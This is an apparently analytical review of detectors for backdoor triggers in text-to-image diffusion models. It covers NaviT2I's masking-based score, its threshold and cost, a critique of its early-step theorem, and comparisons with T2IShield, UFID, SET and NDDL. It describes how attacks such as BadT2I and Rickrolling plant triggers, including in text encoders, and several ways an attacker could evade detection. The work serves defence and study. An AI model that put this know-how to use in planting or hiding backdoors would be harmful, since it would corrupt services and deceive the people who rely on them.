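If the earlier prompt about the dog and the couch had a zero-width space in front and a patch as the target, UFID's extra phrases would put Iron Man in one picture and a dishwasher in another. Every picture would have the patch, but otherwise they would differ about as much as pictures from a clean prompt. T2IShield would also have little to detect, because BadT2I's trigger draws attention mainly at the patch, and "dog" and "couch" keep their own attention maps.

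Backdoors with object targets are no easier to detect. Every picture for "beautiful cat" contains a zebra, but ordinary cat prompts also produce the same animal every time, so that consistency isn't suspicious. With a style target, every picture might look like a Rembrandt while its contents still follow the prompt. According to Zhai and colleagues, trigger dominance holds only for attacks that replace the entire image.

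Their results for T2IShield and UFID largely support this. The table groups the eight backdoors by target and gives each group's average AUROC in per cent.

| Target | Backdoors | T2IShield, Frobenius test | T2IShield, covariance test | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 3 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 89.5 |
| Style | 1 | 50.3 | 80.2 | 69.1 |
| Patch | 2 | 50.0 | 66.4 | 55.0 |
| Object | 2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 53.4 |
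| All eight | 8 | 66.2 | 78.0 | 69.3 |

Zhai and colleagues say that both detectors fall to nearly random guessing when the target is not the whole image. That is fair for the Frobenius test but understates the covariance test, which scored 80.2% on the style backdoor. Some assimilation may occur even when the trigger does not change the picture's content. But not all of these middling scores are dependable. When Zhai and colleagues repeated the tests with other captions and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the covariance test still scored 73.0% on the style backdoor, but its score on BadT2I's sentence trigger dropped from 70.7% to 50.9%.

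Whole-image targets aren't all equally easy, either. UFID scored 95.7% and 99.9% on the two VillanDiffusion backdoors but only 72.9% on Rickrolling. A likely reason is that VillanDiffusion reproduces one particular image, whereas Rickrolling draws a new whale each time. (This 72.9% is well below the 90% that Guan and colleagues measured on their own version of the attack.)

The argument can also fail because of the model. Zhai and colleagues planted the Rickrolling backdoor in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a diffusion transformer, and UFID's AUROC fell to 48.3% even when the target was the whole image. They attributed this to the model's sensitivity to changes in the prompt. They couldn't run T2IShield at all, because it needs the attention maps of a UNet.

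Both detectors also work only on finished pictures. T2IShield uses the maps from all 50 denoising steps, and UFID's four pictures take 200 steps. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, Zhai and colleagues measured 7.4 seconds per prompt for T2IShield and 33.0 seconds for UFID. This comparison is a little unfair to T2IShield, since a clean prompt needs its 50 steps anyway. Wang and colleagues measured only 9.4 milliseconds of extra work for the Frobenius test and 11.7 for the covariance test. But T2IShield can't save any computation on a triggered prompt, because it flags the prompt only after all 50 steps have run. UFID's additional pictures require more computation for every user, although Guan and colleagues found only a slight slowdown on a server with four much larger graphics cards.

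### What happens to the neurons

Zhai and colleagues also looked for trigger dominance in the network's activations. They used neuron coverage, a software testing measure of the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set value. They masked one token of a prompt and recorded how much coverage changed at each denoising step. They did this for the trigger in a triggered prompt, an ordinary word in a triggered prompt, and a word in a clean prompt, and averaged over 500 samples.

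Under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt barely changed the coverage, as trigger dominance predicts. Under BadT2I and EvilEdit, masking an ordinary word did change the coverage, so those words still influenced the network despite the trigger.

The target is the more likely explanation for this split, since the location of the backdoor can't account for it. VillanDiffusion and BadT2I both alter the denoiser but fall on opposite sides, while Rickrolling alters the text encoder and behaves like VillanDiffusion. However, four backdoored models are a small sample, and coverage is a crude measure because it misses any change that doesn't push a neuron past the set value.

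In all four models, however, masking the trigger changed the coverage more than masking a word in a clean prompt did, though the difference was smaller under BadT2I and EvilEdit. This difference can appear even when the other words keep their influence. NaviT2I therefore looks for a single token with an unusually large effect.

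## Neuron activation variation and the score built on it

NaviT2I turns the effects of masking each token into a single score for the prompt. Zhai and colleagues first published the method as NaviDet, with the same formulas.

The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Encode the prompt, run the first denoising step from a chosen starting noise, and record each layer's output.
2. Replace one token with a padding token and run the same step again from the same noise. Repeat this for every token except stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "with".
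3. For each masked version, add up how much the layers' outputs changed.
4. Divide that sum by the distance between the two encoded prompts.
5. Divide the largest of the results by the average of the ordinary ones. This is the prompt's score.
6. Flag the prompt if its score is well above the scores of clean prompts.

The measurement is simple, and most of the design is in the divisions. Each division removes a reason unrelated to a backdoor trigger for one number to be larger than another.

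### Masking a token

Zhai and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "mignneko A street sign on city with tall buildings." The first word is the trigger for one of the VillanDiffusion backdoors, and the tokenizer splits it into two tokens. NaviT2I skips the stopwords "a", "on" and "with" and the full stop, which leaves seven tokens to mask: "mign", "neko", "street", "sign", "city", "tall" and "buildings". Their clean example, "A boy walking in the ocean with surf board under his hand", has six such tokens.

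The padding token normally fills the unused positions after a short prompt. Replacing "street" with it removes the word but keeps every other token in its position. Deleting "street" would move every later token forward by one position, and that shift alone would change their vectors.

Masking "mign" leaves only half of the trigger, so the backdoor should no longer activate. The denoiser then starts to generate a street sign instead of the attacker's picture of a hacker, and many of its activations change. The activations change little when "tall" is masked, because the trigger is still intact. In a clean prompt, masking any one word should have a moderate effect. NaviT2I uses activations from only the first denoising step, when the prompt most influences the denoiser's prediction.

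In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, Li and colleagues warn against always using the same substitute token, because it can bias the result or interact with the backdoor. Their own detector also replaces tokens, but only to find the trigger in a prompt it has already flagged. They start with a list of words that carry little meaning and keep those that barely change the scores of clean prompts. They then try each remaining word in every position and take the median result for each position. This is more careful than using one padding token, but it multiplies the number of runs.

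The bias is probably less serious for NaviT2I. It puts the same padding token into each position and then compares the positions with each other, so any effect the token has at all of them largely cancels out. An interaction between the padding token and the backdoor would not cancel, because it would affect some positions more than others.

### Measuring the change

Let $c$ be the prompt, $c_k$ the same prompt with its $k$-th non-stopword token masked, and $A^{(\ell)}(c)$ the output of layer $\ell$ for prompt $c$. NaviT2I treats two kinds of layer differently.

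The first kind is the linear layers, which here include the attention layers. The output of such a layer is a table with $N_\ell$ rows, one for each position, and $d_\ell$ columns. The change in the layer is the average absolute difference between the two tables:

$$\delta^{(\ell)}(c,c_k)=\frac{1}{N_\ell d_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{N_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{d_\ell}\left|A^{(\ell)}_{ij}(c)-A^{(\ell)}_{ij}(c_k)\right|.$$

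Dividing by the number of entries keeps larger layers from counting for more just because of their size. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a typical layer at the finest grid outputs 320 values at each of 64 × 64 positions, or about 1.3 million in all. A typical layer at the coarsest grid outputs 1,280 values at each of 8 × 8 positions, or about 82,000. Without the division, the first layer would count for 16 times as much as the second.

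The second kind is the convolutional layers. Their output consists of $D_\ell$ channels, each a grid of $H_\ell \times W_\ell$ values. NaviT2I first averages each channel over its grid,

$$a^{(\ell)}_d(c)=\frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell}\sum_{h=1}^{H_\ell}\sum_{w=1}^{W_\ell}A^{(\ell)}_{dhw}(c),$$

and only then compares the two prompts:

$$\delta^{(\ell)}(c,c_k)=\frac{1}{D_\ell}\sum_{d=1}^{D_\ell}\left|a^{(\ell)}_d(c)-a^{(\ell)}_d(c_k)\right|.$$

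The order makes a difference. Suppose a channel has four positions, and masking a token raises the value at one of them by 0.8, lowers another by 0.8 and leaves the other two unchanged. The formula for linear layers would give a change of 0.4, while the one for convolutional layers would give zero because the channel's average hasn't changed. Zhai and colleagues presumably wanted to ignore small shifts in where something appears in the picture and record only whether there is more or less of it. The drawback is that a convolutional layer will contribute little when a backdoor affects only one corner, though the linear layers still record such a change in full.

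The activation variation of the whole denoiser is the sum over its layers:

$$\delta(c,c_k)=\sum_{\ell}\delta^{(\ell)}(c,c_k).$$

This sum corrects for the size of a layer but not for the size of its activations. If a layer's activations are around 10 and change by 5%, the layer adds 0.5 to the sum. If another layer's activations are around 0.1 and double, that layer adds only 0.1, although its behaviour has changed far more. The layers with the largest activations therefore mostly determine the total. A defender could divide each layer's change by its usual variation on clean prompts, but would then also have to estimate that variation from a limited set of prompts.

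A diffusion transformer has hardly any convolutional layers, so there nearly all of the sum comes from the formula for linear layers.

### Allowing for what the word means

Masking "ocean" in the prompt about the boy removes the picture's whole setting, while masking "hand" changes much less. A detector that used only $\delta$ would flag "ocean" as suspicious, although the model is just following the prompt. The same problem arose with the cartoonish bunny, where an ordinary word changed the whole look of the image.

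NaviT2I therefore divides the change in the denoiser by the change in the text. It takes the text encoder's output $T$ for both versions of the prompt and measures the straight-line distance between them:

$$D(c,c_k)=\left\lVert T(c)-T(c_k)\right\rVert_2, \qquad V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{D(c,c_k)}.$$

$V_k$ is the change in the denoiser per unit of change in the encoded prompt. The table shows an example for the clean prompt. The numbers in it, and in the later examples based on these two prompts, are invented.

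| Masked token | Change in the denoiser, $\delta$ | Distance between the encoded prompts, $D$ | Value, $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 7.8 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| walking | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| ocean | 9.0 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| surf | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| board | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| hand | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The raw change for "ocean" is 4.5 times that for "hand". After the division, the two are nearly equal and no token stands out.

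Dividing by the distance $D$ also removes at least part of the effect of word order. Masking an early word alters more of the encoder's vectors than masking a late one, so early words tend to produce both larger changes in the denoiser and a larger $D$, whatever they mean.

A trigger should get a high value because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it far more strongly than its meaning warrants. BadT2I's zero-width space is the clearest case. BadT2I does not change the text encoder, so the distance $D$ is the same as in a clean model and only $\delta$ is larger.

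### From token values to one score

Each prompt now has one value for every masked token, and NaviT2I has to turn them into a single number. It could simply take the largest, but some prompts move the denoiser more than others across the board. It therefore divides the largest value by a typical one from the same prompt:

$$S(c)=\frac{\max(V)}{\text{mean}(V')},$$

where $V'$ contains only the values below the 75th percentile of $V$. If every value in a prompt doubled, the score would stay the same.

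Suppose the tokens of the triggered prompt, from "mign" to "buildings", have the values 4.1, 3.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.0. The 75th percentile is 2.15, halfway between the fifth smallest value, 1.1, and the sixth, 3.2. Both halves of the trigger are above it, so they are left out of the average. The mean of the other five values is 0.96, and the score is 4.1 / 0.96 = 4.27.

For the clean prompt in the table, the percentile is 1.075. Four values lie below it and their mean is 0.925, which gives a score of 1.3 / 0.925 = 1.41. (Without the division by $D$, the same calculation on the raw changes would have given 3.30.)

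Removing the top quarter of the values matters most when a trigger consists of several tokens. If NaviT2I left out only the largest value, the average would still include the 3.2 for "neko". The mean would rise to 1.33 and the score would fall to 3.08, so the second half of the trigger would make the first half harder to detect.

The 75th percentile is a compromise. At the 90th percentile, the average includes "neko" again and the score returns to 3.08. At the 50th, the triggered prompt has a higher score, 4.82, but the average uses only two values, so one unusually weak word could raise the score of a harmless prompt. The clean prompt's score already rises to 1.53 at this setting.

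A very long trigger in a short prompt could still defeat the rule. If five of the seven values belonged to the trigger, say 4.1, 3.5, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8, and the other two were 0.9 and 0.8, the percentile cutoff would remove only the top two. The mean of the rest would be 2.14 and the score would drop to 1.92, not far above an ordinary prompt's score.

The formula also fails on very short prompts. A prompt like "a cat" has only one token to mask, so no value lies below the percentile and there is nothing to divide by. The prompt "beautiful cat", which is the whole EvilEdit trigger, gives two values, and the score is the larger divided by the smaller. If masking either word disables the backdoor, both values could be high and the score close to 1. Photo captions are long enough to avoid this, but people do type two-word prompts, so a defender would need a separate rule for them.

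### Setting the threshold

NaviT2I flags a prompt if $S(c) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. Zhai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume, as T2IShield does, that the defender knows the type of backdoor, and they set the threshold from clean prompts alone. They compute the scores of the defender's clean prompts, fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to them, and use

$$\tau=\mu_{\text{clean}}+m\,\sigma_{\text{clean}},$$

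where $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the mean of the clean scores, $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ is their standard deviation and $m$ is 1.2. A higher $m$ gives fewer false alarms and more missed triggers.

If the clean scores had a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold would be 1.96. The triggered prompt scores 4.27, far above the threshold, and the clean prompt scores 1.41, below it. The prompt with five trigger values out of seven would fall just below the threshold and go undetected.

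A multiplier of 1.2 is low. If clean scores were normally distributed, about 11.5% of clean prompts would exceed the threshold. They can't be exactly normal, because scores have no upper limit but can't fall below 1, since the largest value in a prompt is always at least as large as the average of the smaller ones. A few clean prompts with one dominant word could stretch the distribution to the right, which would raise the threshold by increasing both the mean and the standard deviation.

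The rule isn't specific to NaviT2I. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, Li and colleagues use the same formula in their own detector, which scores something quite different. They use it both to decide whether a prompt is suspicious and to identify which of its tokens belong to the trigger.

### Why simpler measures do worse

Neuron coverage, the measure with which Zhai and colleagues first noticed the effect of triggers, has a simple formula. For $n$ neurons with activations $a_i(c)$ and a level $h$,

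$$NC(c)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i: a_i(c)>h\,\},$$

where $\#$ counts the neurons that satisfy the condition. A natural shortcut would be to use coverage itself as the detector.

Neuron coverage barely works when used directly as one number per prompt, with an average AUROC of 54.5%. The change in coverage after masking a token averaged 71.1%, slightly above UFID but below T2IShield's covariance test. NaviT2I averaged 96.3%.

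Coverage misses large changes that don't cross the level and gives full weight to tiny ones that do. With a level of 0.5, a neuron that goes from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as newly active. And if one neuron rises above the level while another falls below it, the total stays the same. Coverage still showed a difference between averages over 500 prompts, because averaging evens out much of this noise, but a detector has to work on one prompt at a time.

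The improvement from 54.5% to 71.1% suggests that masking helps even with a poor measure. A prompt's coverage depends on everything in it, including harmless content such as its subject. Comparing the prompt with a masked copy of itself removes most of the effect of this harmless content.

A second alternative is to keep the full activation values but skip the masking. BadActs, a defence designed for text classifiers, flags inputs whose activations are abnormal compared with clean inputs. Zhai and colleagues report that it had an AUROC of only 2.0% against BadT2I with the zero-width space trigger, which means the triggered prompts almost always looked more normal than the clean ones.

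The activations therefore do contain information about the trigger, but the trigger probably shifts them in an unexpected direction, towards their average. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 2 to 8 on clean prompts, depending on what they describe, with an average of 5. If the trigger pulls the activation towards 5 whatever the prompt describes, triggered prompts will fall in the middle of the normal range, and a detector that looks for extreme values will rate them as the safest.

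NaviT2I avoids this problem in two ways. It compares a prompt with a masked version of itself, so most of the variation between subjects cancels out. It also uses absolute differences, which measure the size of a change in activation but not its direction. If masking the trigger moves the neuron's activation from 5 back to 8, the change counts as 3, the same as a move from 8 to 11.

### The cost of a check

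NaviT2I needs one denoising step for the original prompt and one for each masked version. With $K$ non-stopword tokens, that makes $K+1$ steps and $K+1$ runs of the text encoder:

$$\text{time}=(K+1)\times(\text{one encoder run}+\text{one denoising step}).$$

The denoiser is much larger than the encoder, so the number of denoising steps largely determines how long a check takes. Captions in MS-COCO, the public dataset Zhai and colleagues tested on, have about six non-stopwords on average, so a typical check takes about seven steps, compared with T2IShield's 50. NaviT2I also doesn't need to decode any latents into images.

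On an RTX 3090 graphics card, NaviT2I's check took an average of 1.24 seconds, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33.0 for UFID. That is 16.7% of T2IShield's time, slightly more than the 14% that the step counts alone would suggest, because each step took about 0.18 seconds, compared with about 0.15 for T2IShield. Part of the difference must come from running the text encoder seven times, and comparing the outputs of so many layers also takes time.

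NaviT2I saves time over T2IShield only if many prompts contain triggers. T2IShield adds almost nothing to the time needed to make a clean image, whereas NaviT2I adds 1.24 seconds. NaviT2I recovers that time only when it blocks a prompt before the image is made. On these figures, about one prompt in six would have to contain a trigger for the time saved to make up for the time spent on all the checks. Few services will see that many attacks, so the main reason to choose NaviT2I over T2IShield has to be what it detects. Compared with UFID, NaviT2I saves time on every prompt.

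Long prompts take longer to check. Zhai and colleagues estimate that the worst case, a prompt that fills all 77 token positions with non-stopwords, takes about as long as generating one image, and they consider such prompts unrealistic. Their time estimate is a little optimistic. Two of the 77 positions hold markers for the start and end of the text, which leaves 75 tokens and 76 steps. At the measured speed, those steps would take more than 13 seconds, nearly twice as long as generating an image normally.

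Long prompts with few stopwords are not so rare, since many people write image prompts as lists of keywords, with a subject followed by styles and qualities. Checking a list with 40 such tokens would take about as long as generating the image. The masked versions don't depend on each other, though, so a service with enough memory could run them in parallel. This would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

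### What the design takes for granted

The score rises only if a few tokens stand out from the rest. Zhai and colleagues argue that this will often be true even of longer triggers, because they believe the influence of such a trigger remains concentrated. They also point out that attackers usually want the backdoor to activate only when all of the trigger's tokens are present, so that it doesn't activate by accident. Masking any one of those tokens then deactivates the backdoor. BadT2I's attackers trained their model this way, so only the full phrase worked.

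That argument does not cover a trigger that appears twice. If someone inserts two zero-width spaces, masking one leaves the other active, so neither may seem important on its own. It is unclear how serious this is. In one Rickrolling example, Zhai and colleagues replace all four o's in "A very pretty wooden board with a pizza on it". If their test prompts had the same form, repetition did little harm to detection, since the AUROC on that backdoor was 99.9%.

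A trigger that isn't tied to particular tokens is a more fundamental problem. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 54.9% for NaviT2I against IBA, which uses sentence structure as its trigger.

The design also assumes that stopwords are not triggers, because they occur so often in ordinary text that a backdoor tied to one would activate all the time. This holds for a single word like "with", but not for an unusual sequence of stopwords like "with the of", which hardly ever occurs in a prompt. NaviT2I would not mask any part of that sequence.

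A trigger that is only partly made of stopwords is less of a concern because it still has words to mask, such as "like" and "photo" in "I like this photo." *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* reports that, of five attacks tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, NaviT2I had its lowest AUROC, 80.4%, on STEBA. STEBA's trigger, "A Object:", contains the stopword "a", but that probably doesn't explain the low score. "Object" could still be masked, and all five detectors in the comparison had their lowest AUROC on STEBA, including ones that don't treat stopwords differently from other words.

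Finally, NaviT2I measures the distance $D$ between two prompts with the model's own text encoder, which the attacker may have altered. This could matter for Rickrolling, whose encoder places a triggered prompt close to the target description. Masking the trigger therefore moves the encoded prompt a long way, and the large $D$ lowers the value of the token NaviT2I needs to catch. Masking an ordinary word hardly moves the encoded prompt, and dividing by such a small $D$ could raise that word's value.

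On paper, then, NaviT2I should struggle with Rickrolling. Yet its AUROC was 99.9% in the tests by Zhai and colleagues, and the same in those for *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. A high score shows only that some token stood out, and it could in principle have been an ordinary word with a tiny $D$. Li and colleagues, however, also tested whether NaviT2I could pick out the trigger itself. With Rickrolling's special character, it identified the trigger exactly in 93.3% of triggered prompts. The activations must therefore usually change by even more than the distance does. (Their figure for the sentence trigger, 81.5%, is harder to interpret. An exact match should include "I" and "this", which NaviT2I normally skips, so they must either have masked stopwords too or left them out of the count.)

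The poisoned text encoder probably isn't the main reason the detector fails on IBA either, because Rickrolling also hides its backdoor there and the detector catches it.

Still, the formula does not prevent an attacker from designing an encoder that inflates $D$ for the trigger. For version 1 of Stable Diffusion, the defender could guard against this by measuring the distance with the original, public CLIP encoder. That would not work for a personalised model whose trigger is a newly learned token, because the original encoder has no vector for that token.

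## Why the detector reads only the first denoising step

Making an image usually takes about 50 denoising steps, but NaviT2I uses activations from only the first. Zhai and colleagues justify this with a pattern they call early-step activation variation, in which masking a trigger changes the denoiser's activations more than masking an ordinary token does, with the widest gap in the first few steps.

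The researchers noticed the pattern in their neuron coverage experiment, where the gap appeared early in all four backdoored models. They also offer a theorem, an experiment that switches prompts partway through generation, and a test of the detector at later steps.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns one noisy latent $x_t$ and two different prompts, $c$ and $c'$. If the denoiser is perfectly trained, the noise it predicts under one prompt can differ from the noise it predicts under the other by at most

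$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,e^{-1/(2\sigma_t^2)},$$

where $C$ is a constant.

Here $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise relative to the image, so that $x_t = x + \sigma_t\epsilon$ for a clean image $x$ and standard random noise $\epsilon$. Stable Diffusion also shrinks the image as it adds noise, but dividing by the shrinkage factor gives this form. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $\sigma$ is about 14 at the start of generation and close to zero at the end.

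The other quantity, $\alpha$, limits how strongly a prompt can favour or rule out an image. Every image must have a probability between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ under every prompt. A prompt about a dog can therefore make a picture of a boat very unlikely but not impossible.

Zhai and colleagues prove the theorem for a finite set of training images. Any of these could be the one under the noise, so an ideal denoiser's best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of them all. The weight of image $x$ is

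$$s_c(x)=\frac{q(x\mid c)\,\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-x\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{x'}q(x'\mid c)\,\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)},$$

where $q(x\mid c)$ is the probability of the image given the prompt. The exponential favours images close to the noisy latent. When $\sigma$ is large, it is nearly the same for every image, so the prompt decides the weights. When $\sigma$ is small, the closest image takes almost all the weight under any prompt. The two guesses are then nearly identical, and so are the two noise predictions.

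Suppose there are only two possible images, a dog and a boat. A prompt about a dog gives the dog image a probability of 0.9 and a prompt about a boat gives it 0.1, so $\alpha$ is 0.1. The noisy latent is slightly closer to the dog image, and its squared distance to that image is 1 less than its squared distance to the boat image. The table shows the dog image's share of the denoiser's guess.

| $\sigma$ | $\exp(-1/(2\sigma^2))$ | Weight of the dog, dog prompt | Weight of the dog, boat prompt |
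|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.997 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.937 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.985 | 0.451 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000037 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the start of denoising, the guess depends almost entirely on the prompt. By the time $\sigma$ reaches 0.2, the guess is 99.997% dog even if the prompt asks for a boat.

A second version of the theorem gives the noise level below which the two predictions differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Ignoring constants, and with $\alpha$ still at 0.1, a tolerance of 0.01 gives $\sigma = 0.27$. A tolerance a hundred times stricter lowers $\sigma$ only to 0.21, so the prompt's effect disappears quickly as the noise falls through this range.

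Zhai and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes a difference only at the very beginning of a generation. They report that the cosine similarity between a model's predictions under different prompts exceeds 0.9999 after eight steps. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by less than about 1.4% of their length.

### What the theorem can't show

The theorem supports the detector much less than it appears to. Comparing the theorem and its proof with what NaviT2I needs reveals the problems below, which Zhai and colleagues don't discuss.

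The main problem is that the theorem gives only an upper bound. It limits how much the prompt can matter late in a generation, but the actual difference at step 1 could be anything below the bound, including zero. The theorem also applies to any two prompts, so it doesn't explain why masking a trigger should stand out from masking the word "couch".

It also can't explain why detection should get worse at later steps. If every token's effect shrank to a thousandth of its original size at some late step, the triggered "mignneko" prompt would still score 4.27, because the score is a ratio and the shrinkage cancels out. Detection gets worse only if the trigger's effect shrinks more than the effects of the other words, or if all the effects become too small to distinguish from random variation.

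The theorem is also about the denoiser's final output, while NaviT2I measures activations in the layers inside it. Two prompts can produce very different activations in the middle of the network and nearly the same prediction at the end. In a UNet, for example, the cross-attention layers compute their keys and values from the encoded prompt alone, so the difference between two prompts' keys is exactly the same at step 50 as at step 1.

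The assumption about $\alpha$ is also a problem for VillanDiffusion, which ties its trigger to one particular picture of a hacker. The better the backdoor works, the closer that picture's probability gets to 1, leaving almost none for any other picture. This pushes $\alpha$ towards zero and $1/\alpha$ towards infinity, so the bound no longer limits anything. If one prompt allowed only picture A and another only picture B, an ideal denoiser would predict A for the first and B for the second at every step, so the prompt would matter right to the end. NaviT2I still detects both VillanDiffusion backdoors very well, so its success there must have some other explanation.

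Even without a backdoor, $\alpha$ can be at most one in a million if there are a million training images, because the probabilities of all the images add up to 1. Ignoring $C$, the bound at $\sigma = 0.2$ is then about 3.7 rather than 0.0000037. There is also little reason to treat a denoiser modified by EvilEdit as perfectly trained, because EvilEdit changes it without any training.

There is a slip in the proof, too. It ends with a bound on the squared difference between the two predicted images, whereas the theorem is about predicted noise. Part of this is easy to repair, since the same argument works without the squaring and gives the same exponential. But converting an image prediction into a noise prediction means dividing by $\sigma$, so the bound should be

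$$\frac{C}{\alpha\,\sigma_t}\,e^{-1/(2\sigma_t^2)}.$$

The extra factor matters little at the end of a generation, where the exponential is very small, but it changes the bound a lot at the start. Without $C$ and $\alpha$, the bound is 0.07 at $\sigma = 14$, rises to 0.61 at $\sigma = 1$ and then falls again. The low value at the start makes sense because the first latent is almost pure noise, so an ideal denoiser should predict nearly the same noise for any prompt. In the example with the dog and the boat, the noise predictions differ about 19 times as much at $\sigma = 0.5$ as at $\sigma = 14$, even though the predictions of the final image differ most at the start.

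The theorem also doesn't identify a particular step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4's usual schedule, $\sigma$ falls to 1 only around step 32 of 50, so the exponential, taken literally, would leave the prompt plenty of influence for more than half of the generation. However, the 1 in the exponent replaces a difference between squared distances, which could be far larger in a latent with 16,384 values. The closest image would then dominate much earlier. The theorem gives a plausible reason why the prompt loses influence at some point, but only experiments can justify choosing step 1.

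### Switching prompts during a generation

To see which steps determine the picture, Zhai and colleagues used two prompts within a single 50-step generation, one containing the trigger and the other identical except for the missing trigger. They tested BadT2I's zero-width space with the prompt about the dog and the couch, and Rickrolling's Oriya characters with the prompt about a pizza on a wooden board.

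In both cases, the first prompt determined the outcome, even though the second was used for more of the steps. The target appeared when generation began with the triggered prompt, and the backdoor did not activate when it began with the clean prompt.

The result for BadT2I is more surprising. Its target is only a patch in a corner, which a model could presumably paint over an existing scene, yet adding the trigger late had no visible effect. The patch also persisted after the trigger was removed. This fits the idea behind the theorem, since a denoiser tends to complete a half-finished patch regardless of the prompt.

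Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with only one sentence per backdoor, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It also shows how several early steps together affect the picture, so activations at step 1 could still be a poor place to look for the cause. A clean model might behave the same way if someone switched from "dog" to "boat" partway through, and Zhai and colleagues cite other studies that found early steps especially important.

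The switching experiment still helps assess one way an attacker might evade the detector. A denoiser receives the noise level as an input, so an attacker who retrains it could try to make it ignore the trigger at the highest noise levels. NaviT2I would then detect nothing unusual at step 1. The experiment suggests that such a backdoor would fail if it started too late, at least in models like these two, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that skips only the first step or two.

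### Detection at later steps

The most direct evidence is a test in which Zhai and colleagues ran NaviT2I with activations from different steps of a 50-step generation. The detector's AUROC gradually fell as they moved to later steps. Unlike the theorem, this test uses the actual activations and score. It doesn't show why detection gets worse, but the reason hardly matters for choosing a step.

One likely reason is that every masked version of the prompt still has the same latent at step 1, which makes the comparison fairest there. If each version is then generated separately, the latents drift apart. By step 20, masking "couch" may have produced a different room, and the activations will reflect the room as well as the missing word. This could make ordinary words look more important and the trigger stand out less.

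Zhai and colleagues also choose step 1 because it takes little computation. Running all seven versions of a typical caption as far as step 8 would take 56 passes through the denoiser, more than generating the image requires.

Reading only the first step saves fewer passes if the defender shares one latent across the prompts. The defender could run only the original prompt to step 8, then try the six masked versions on the resulting latent, for a total of 14 passes. If the prompt were clean, the model could continue from there, so the first eight passes would not be wasted. This would also let the defender check an early step chosen at random, which would hinder an attacker who knew that NaviT2I checks only step 1. The defender would have to test whether the score works as well on a shared latent.

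### Detectors that need more than one step

Two detectors from 2026 seem to contradict all this, because both do badly when they rely on the earliest steps.

In April, Li and colleagues introduced a detector called SET in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. SET multiplies the cross-attention scores by various factors and checks whether the layers respond as they do for clean prompts. It works best over the first five denoising steps, with an average AUROC of 95.1%. The table shows their results when they changed only the denoising-step setting.

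| Step setting | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 42.0 | 57.2 |
| 5 (default) | 95.1 | 84.8 |
| 7 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| 9 | 30.8 | 49.5 |

Li and colleagues agree that the prompt shapes the latent most directly early on, but they argue that features from the very first steps are too unstable to transfer between attacks. They also argue that the difference between clean and triggered prompts fades later. Their description does not specify whether "7" means the first seven steps or only the seventh.

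With an AUROC of 14.3% at step 1, SET consistently ranked triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones, much as BadActs did with BadT2I. The first step apparently does separate the two groups, but in a direction that a detector trained only on clean prompts can't use.

These results are also suspiciously sensitive to the detector's settings. Training SET on 800 clean prompts instead of 1,000 reduced its AUROC to 61.8%, and using 1,200 reduced it to 44.5%. Since almost any change to the settings lowers AUROC this much, it is hard to know how much of the drop at setting 1 is due to timing.

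NDDL differs even more from NaviT2I. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, published in September, a different Li and colleagues trained a model to predict how a clean generation develops from each step to the next. NDDL flags prompts whose generations depart from that prediction. The group tested three stages of the 50-step process on BadT2I. Detection worked best in steps 16 to 30, second best in steps 31 to 50, and worst in steps 1 to 15.

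The NDDL paper's explanation is that the trigger's effects haven't fully appeared in the early stage, while clean generations vary so much in the late stage that they partly hide the backdoor. The claim about the early stage is plausible, because NDDL takes many of its measurements from the latent, which starts as random noise whether or not the prompt contains a trigger. Some measurements also compare the latent with those from one or two steps earlier, which don't exist at step 1.

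A simple inequality in the same paper shows how the effect can build up. If $e_t$ is the difference between a triggered generation and a clean one after $t$ steps, then

$$\lVert e_{t+1}\rVert \le L_t\lVert e_t\rVert + \lVert\delta_t\rVert,$$

where $\delta_t$ is what the backdoor adds at that step and $L_t$ limits how much the step can magnify an existing difference. Suppose $L_t$ is 1, the two generations start out the same, and the backdoor adds 0.1 at each step. The difference can then be at most 0.1 after one step but up to 1.5 after fifteen. (This is another upper bound, so it shows that differences can accumulate but not that they will.)

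The three sets of results are compatible because the detectors measure different things. NaviT2I measures how the network's response changes when it removes a word, which it can do at the first step. SET compares each prompt with clean prompts, so it needs features that stay steady across different subjects, and several steps seem to provide them. NDDL measures how far a generation has deviated from normal, and that deviation takes time to develop. A trigger can therefore have most of its effect early, even though the consequences are easiest to detect in the middle steps.

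The BadT2I backdoor is a useful test because NDDL's early stage did worst on it. In the same paper, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 96.9% on BadT2I using only step 1. The first step therefore contains enough information to detect that trigger, provided the detector compares the prompt with masked copies of itself.

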